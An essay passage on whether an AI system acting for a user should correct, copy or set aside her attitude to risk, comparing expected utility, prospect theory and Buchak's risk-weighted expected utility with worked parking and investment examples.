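A learner that has separated Marta's values from her attitude to risk still has to decide what to do with that attitude. It could treat her loss aversion and probability weighting as errors and act only on her values. It could take exactly the risks she would take. Or it could do without a model of her risk attitude and use some other guide to act for her. More data wouldn't show which option is right, because people can agree about everything Marta will do and still disagree about what a system should do for her.

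### Correcting them

Experiments in which people depart from expected utility don't refute it as a standard of good choice. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book that attacks this standard, Ahmed distinguishes how people choose from how they should choose. For example, someone who chooses apples over bananas and bananas over cherries should choose apples over cherries. People probably don't always do this, but there is still a good deal to be said for it as a requirement of rationality.

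Clatterbuck and colleagues sort the arguments for expected utility into two kinds. Some start from conditions on rational preference, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and show that anyone whose preferences meet them maximises expected utility. Others try to show that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run.

Two choices show what can happen to someone who doesn't:

- Marta can have $260 for certain or a 25 per cent chance of $1,000.
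- She must also either lose $700 for certain or take a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts that she will take the certain $260 and gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give her a 25 per cent chance of ending up $260 ahead and a 75 per cent chance of ending up $740 behind. If she had picked the other option both times, she would have had a 25 per cent chance of being $300 ahead and a 75 per cent chance of being $700 behind. That is $40 better in either case, at the same odds, so no attitude to risk can justify her choices.

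People also misvalue Oprea's mirrors, which involve no risk. Some of what looks like a risk attitude is therefore probably error, even if his critics are right that confusion about the task inflated the result. If Marta uses a system partly because it calculates better than she does, it seems perverse for the system to reproduce her miscalculations. The health-utility correction follows this reasoning by using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to make decisions.

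The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in 2016, calling it "preference purification". In their view, it treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the agent's true preferences. But nobody has shown that such an agent exists. Attention, memory and feeling produce people's preferences as well as their biases, so removing the biases might not leave any definite preference.

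The difficulty arises in a cafeteria where some customers take the cake if it is at the front of the counter and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, one of these customers might still prefer whichever dessert caught her eye, without making any mistake in reasoning.

Loss aversion raises the same problem. To correct it, a system divides the weight that Marta gives to a $1,000 loss by 2.25, so that it counts only as much as a $1,000 gain. This assumes that her feelings about gains are accurate. She could equally well be underrating her gains, and her choices don't show which. This objection is weaker when someone has made a mistake by her own standards. If a person wants more money but sells a guaranteed $22.50 for $18, we can see her mistake without imagining a rational agent inside her.

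In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging a person's welfare by comparing her choices across different **frames**, which are features of the situation that affect the choice but not what the options are worth, such as the order of a list. If she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame, the method counts A as better for her. If her choices conflict, the method gives no ranking unless there is evidence that she misunderstood the options in one of the frames. An observer can then discard the choices she made in that frame.

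Parking in the alley gives Marta a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 scrape. Suppose she would pay up to $89 to avoid the alley when asked about a single day, but only up to $20 a day when shown the cost for a whole year. She is better off avoiding the alley if that costs less than $20 a day, and better off parking there if avoiding it costs more than $89. Between those two amounts, the method doesn't determine which is better for her.

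This is more honest than picking one of the two figures and calling it her true preference, but a parking app still has to decide whether to avoid the alley when doing so costs $50. The app could narrow the gap between the figures if it found that she had misread the odds in one of the questions. If she had understood both, it would have to ask her which answer she stands by or follow some rule that the method doesn't supply.

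Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether rationality requires maximizing expected utility. Johan Gustafsson has made the most extensive argument they know of that people who don't maximize it can be exploited. He begins by defending the condition that a rational person can compare any two options. Suppose Marta can't rank two jobs, A and B. She might swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, which leaves her with a worse job than she started with. But Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have pointed out that she can avoid this trap without ranking the jobs, by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down.

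Gustafsson uses the condition to argue for the other conditions, so this reply weakens the whole argument. It does less to excuse Marta's $40 loss, because she could compare the options in both choices and her comparisons still led her to a worse result.

### Copying them

The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose book Ahmed was reviewing, thinks expected utility leaves out part of what a rational person has to decide. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she imagines two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility has to treat both as caring less about the second $50 than the first, which is false of Bob.

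In Buchak's view, Bob's beliefs about the coin and his desires for particular outcomes leave open how far he should give up a chance of something better to guarantee something good. His caution is his answer to that question. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, which is to go by the plain average. Buchak sees no more reason to require everyone to give that answer than to require everyone to want the same things.

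In her theory, **risk-weighted expected utility**, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on. The probability of getting u₂ or better is p₂. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, improvements that are less than certain count for less than they would in expected utility, so the person is cautious.

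Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies this to someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up:

| What happens to the start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 0.50 | 4 |
| Great success | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazing success | 0.01 | 7 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would just prefer it. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², its value is

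1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the stable job is clearly better. She has the same beliefs as the expected-utility maximiser and values every outcome the same way. A system that "corrected" her would send her to the start-up for an advantage of 0.01 that she has good reason to think isn't worth the risk.

The theory permits the Allais choices, which expected utility rules out. But it still implies that a gamble can't be worth more than its best outcome or less than its worst, and that raising the chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse.

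### Objections to Buchak's theory

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) objects that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. The cautious person estimates the start-up at 4.01 and the job at 4, but takes the job. Buchak can answer that an average is only one way to rate an option as a means to what someone wants. A critic who insists that it is the only rational way is assuming what he set out to prove.

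Another strategy is to keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. Failing after turning down a safe job may be worse than failing without having had the choice. If the description includes that difference, the cautious person may be maximising expected utility. Buchak argues in her book that her theory isn't just expected utility with more complicated outcomes.

A more practical worry is that people may not want to stick to their plans. Suppose Marta has a 1 per cent chance of getting to choose between a certain $1 million and a 98 per cent chance of $5 million. If she makes the Allais choices, she will plan to go for the $5 million, but switch to the certain $1 million if she gets to choose. She might pay a little to commit herself in advance, and later pay to escape the commitment. Her risk function doesn't determine whether a system that plans ahead for her should follow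 her plan or her later preference.

Critics have built related cases in which a person accepts a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Buchak maintains that none of these arguments shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. In her favour, people who follow her theory never prefer a plainly worse set of bets when they consider the set as a whole, although real people often consider their choices one at a time.

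Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, responds to James Joyce and to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who had questioned how her theory handles the Allais choices and similar bets. Thoma and Weisberg object partly that the examples that make the theory attractive involve one isolated choice, while the formula is meant to cover everything that might happen in a person's life. A person who seems cautious about a gamble in isolation may not be cautious about it when it is one of thousands of risks.

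### How much of prospect theory this defends

Buchak considers cumulative prospect theory related to her own theory because both weight outcomes by rank. She requires only that her risk function never decrease, so it can have the same shape as Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve. Someone who overweights a small chance of disaster could therefore be rational on her view.

Buchak's formula doesn't give loss aversion and the S-shaped curve the same support. It has no reference point, and it uses outcomes described to include everything the person cares about. In one pair of the 1979 problems, most people chose differently when the same final amounts appeared as gains and as losses. The formula gives the same final amounts the same value whatever the person's risk function, so it implies that the person should choose the same way in both problems.

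Losing money may feel worse than failing to win it. If Marta would suffer from the loss for weeks, her suffering belongs in the description of the outcome, and Buchak's theory can include it. But if an app can make her change her choice by rewording the question, with no effect on how she feels afterwards, the theory gives the app no reason to respect the change.

Even where Buchak's defence succeeds, it does not by itself show that a machine should copy anyone's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly bets her retirement savings and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If caution is only her strategy for getting money, as Buchak describes it, she seems to have lost nothing she values. But the bet was bad for her, even though it won, if she also cares about not running such risks.

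So Marta's caution could be rational under Buchak's theory without her AI system having a duty to share it. But her caution bears more on what the system should do than the adviser's example suggests. His bet seems harmless because we know it paid off. When he placed it, he couldn't know the client would end up richer, and he was replacing a reasonable strategy with one she had rejected.

### Many small risks for many people

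An AI system often makes the same kind of decision for thousands or millions of users. Thoma has argued that this creates a problem about whom the system acts for. If it acts for each user, perhaps it should be as cautious as that user is. If it acts for the company or regulator that decides how all such systems behave, the relevant gamble is the combined result of all their decisions, in which independent risks largely cancel out.

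The alley example shows how large the difference can be. The table assumes that r(p) = p², that each dollar counts equally, and that each day's risk is independent. It gives the most it is worth paying per day to avoid a 1 per cent risk of a $1,000 scrape, for different numbers of days considered in one calculation.

| Days considered together | Most worth paying per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | $19.90 |
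| 250 (a working year) | $13.46 |
| 1,000,000 (many drivers) | $10.06 |

The attitude to risk is the same in every row. A developer with this attitude, considering the whole fleet, would set a limit close to the average cost of $10, while a driver considering one morning would pay nearly twice as much.

This is a good argument against copying individual caution into millions of small decisions, but it depends on the risks being independent. If one software fault could scrape every car on the same day, the limit would go back up to $19.90 per car. The average also does little for the drivers whose cars get scraped. A million days in the alley would produce about 10,000 repair bills, and some of those drivers couldn't pay.

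According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak holds that someone choosing for several people, or for a person whose risk attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. For a fleet of parking apps, this could mean paying far more than $10 a day to avoid scrapes.

### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues think that how an AI system should treat human risk attitudes depends on its job. A **proxy** represents its user and should take risks as the user would. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in Marta's name misrepresents her if it is much bolder than she is, even when the meetings go well. An **off-the-shelf tool** is meant to produce good results, so its developer can choose how it handles risk and let users pick between versions.

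Their model for a tool is a menu of investment funds. They reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab, based on hypothetical performance from 1970 to 2014:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | $10,000 grows to | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

An investor can choose from this table without answering any questions about gambles, and she can see what her caution costs. Her choices are limited, since no portfolio is all stocks or all bonds. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose preset risk classes that would work similarly, sorting users by how willing they say they are to take risks. The researchers suspect that such classes may do better than a detailed model of each user, because the available data on individuals are so coarse.

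There are several compromises between fully copying a user's risk attitude and using a single fixed setting. A system could copy the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable. For example, an autonomous car should refuse to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit for a reckless owner. A system could also start from a neutral default and move only part of the way towards the user's attitude. These limits protect other people as well as the user, but someone has to decide what counts as unreasonable, and a developer worried about lawsuits may decide in its own interest.

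Copying is also difficult when a person's risk attitudes conflict. An investor who avoids every short-term risk may end up with too little to retire on, which is a risk she also wants to avoid. A proxy can't defer to both kinds of caution. It could show her the long-term results and ask which risk she would rather take, but then it would be doing more than copying her choices.

Another reason some researchers have given artificial agents human-like risk attitudes is that the results may be good. In *Deep CPT-RL* (2021), agents steered a simulated robot through a crowd, maximising the value that cumulative prospect theory gives to a whole trip. With suitable settings, they had fewer bad outcomes than agents that maximised average reward, and their best outcomes were only slightly worse. In *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar replaced average error with measures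 inspired by cumulative prospect theory and reported improvements in fairness.

These are better examples of tools than of proxies. The designers could choose whatever curve gave the results they wanted, and nobody asked whether a particular user wanted the machine to share her attitude to risk. An ordinary safety rule that reduced collisions just as well would be an equally good choice, even if it didn't resemble human psychology.

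### Ignoring them

In an online discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski was more sceptical of the whole project. He doubted that anyone would find a "super-prospect theory" that captured human inconsistencies well enough to help align AI systems. Prospect theory fits experiments better than expected utility does, but he did not think it fits well enough to be a basic assumption. It also lacks the kind of argument that supports expected utility theory, since expected utility at least describes how a person might want her preferences to fit together.

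He suggested assuming very little instead. A system could assume that people can answer questions, but not that they will answer the same question the same way twice. The standard for whether it serves them well should then depend as little as possible on any specific theory of human irrationality.

The evidence on human choices gives this view a lot of support. The best model varies from person to person, fitted values of λ depend on the questions people are asked, and a system that relies on a list of known biases will go wrong wherever the list is incomplete. If the model is unreliable, leaving it out may be safer.

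Another participant in the discussion replied that some such theory is necessary, because a system can't respect every inconsistent preference and needs a way to tell which ones matter. He gave the example of a parent who loves his children and likes chocolate. The parent sometimes gets upset with his children and doesn't want them around, but he nearly always wants chocolate. A system that favored the more consistent preference would rank chocolate above his children.

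That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid theory by collecting more data on behaviour. But the parent could solve it without a general theory of inconsistency, by explaining that his bad moods don't reflect how much he loves his children. The example shows that a system needs some standard for judging preferences, which a descriptive model like prospect theory doesn't provide, however accurate it is.

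Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. They don't think it should simply try to satisfy people's preferences, because preferences come from deeper values and reasons, vary between situations and change over time. They note that chatbot training already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true rather than say what they want for themselves.

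They propose that a general assistant should behave as a good human assistant ideally would. Such an assistant wouldn't assume that someone's preferences in one situation carry over to another. When a choice was hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would respect the person's values even when they conflicted with an immediate request, and it would refuse to help them harm others. An app that followed this ideal wouldn't use Marta's choices about parking to decide how she should invest her pension.

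A system that follows these norms would still need to take risk attitudes into account. A good financial adviser asks how much risk the client can tolerate, so a system built on the norms of that job would have to ask too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant needs to learn its user's preferences, and they allow ordinary reward learning in narrow settings such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A norm like "take reasonable care" also doesn't determine whether a parking app should pay $20 or $60 to avoid a scrape.

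*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) supports involving the affected communities in agreeing on norms, but warns that they would have to do the work of explaining their values, and that the results may depend on how well organised they are. If well-organised groups had more say, the norms for taking risks could reflect the attitudes of people who can easily withstand a loss.

### Paying to avoid a 1 per cent loss

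Suppose Marta pays $60 a day more to park in a garage than in an alley, where her car would have a 1 per cent chance each day of a scrape that costs $1,000 to repair. Over 250 working days, she pays an extra $15,000 to avoid repairs that would cost $2,500 on average. She now lets an app choose where she parks.

An app that corrected her would use the alley. The chance that a year's repairs would cost more than the garage is less than one in a hundred million, so the case for correction is about as strong here as it can be. It still assumes that the $1,000 covers everything she minds about a scrape. If she needs the car to take her mother to hospital, a day without it may matter far more to her than the repair bill, and an expected-utility calculation could favour the garage too.

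An app that copied Marta completely would keep using the garage, because prospect theory puts the most she would pay for it at $89. If the app kept her probability weighting but dropped her loss aversion, as Buchak's theory suggests when the loss is only money, that limit would fall to about $40 and the app would choose the alley. Buchak would allow a risk function steep enough near certainty to justify paying $60, but it would be Marta's only if she applied it elsewhere too, which would mean accepting $9,400 for certain in place of a 99 per cent chance of $10,000.

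An app that followed the norms of a good assistant would show her the yearly figures and ask. She might say she hadn't realized she was spending so much, in which case the alley is the obvious choice. Or she might say she couldn't pay a $1,000 bill all at once. The app could then point out that after 17 days in the alley she would have saved enough to cover one, and that the chance of a scrape in that time is about 16 per cent.

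Or she might understand the figures and say that she still wants the garage. A proxy would do as she asked, and so would a good assistant, since it is her money and the choice harms nobody else. Anyone who wants to overrule her has to explain what mistake she is still making. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection is hardest to answer here. If the 1 per cent risk were of injuring a cyclist, however, the app shouldn't let Marta set its limit, whether she would pay $89 to avoid the accident or nothing.
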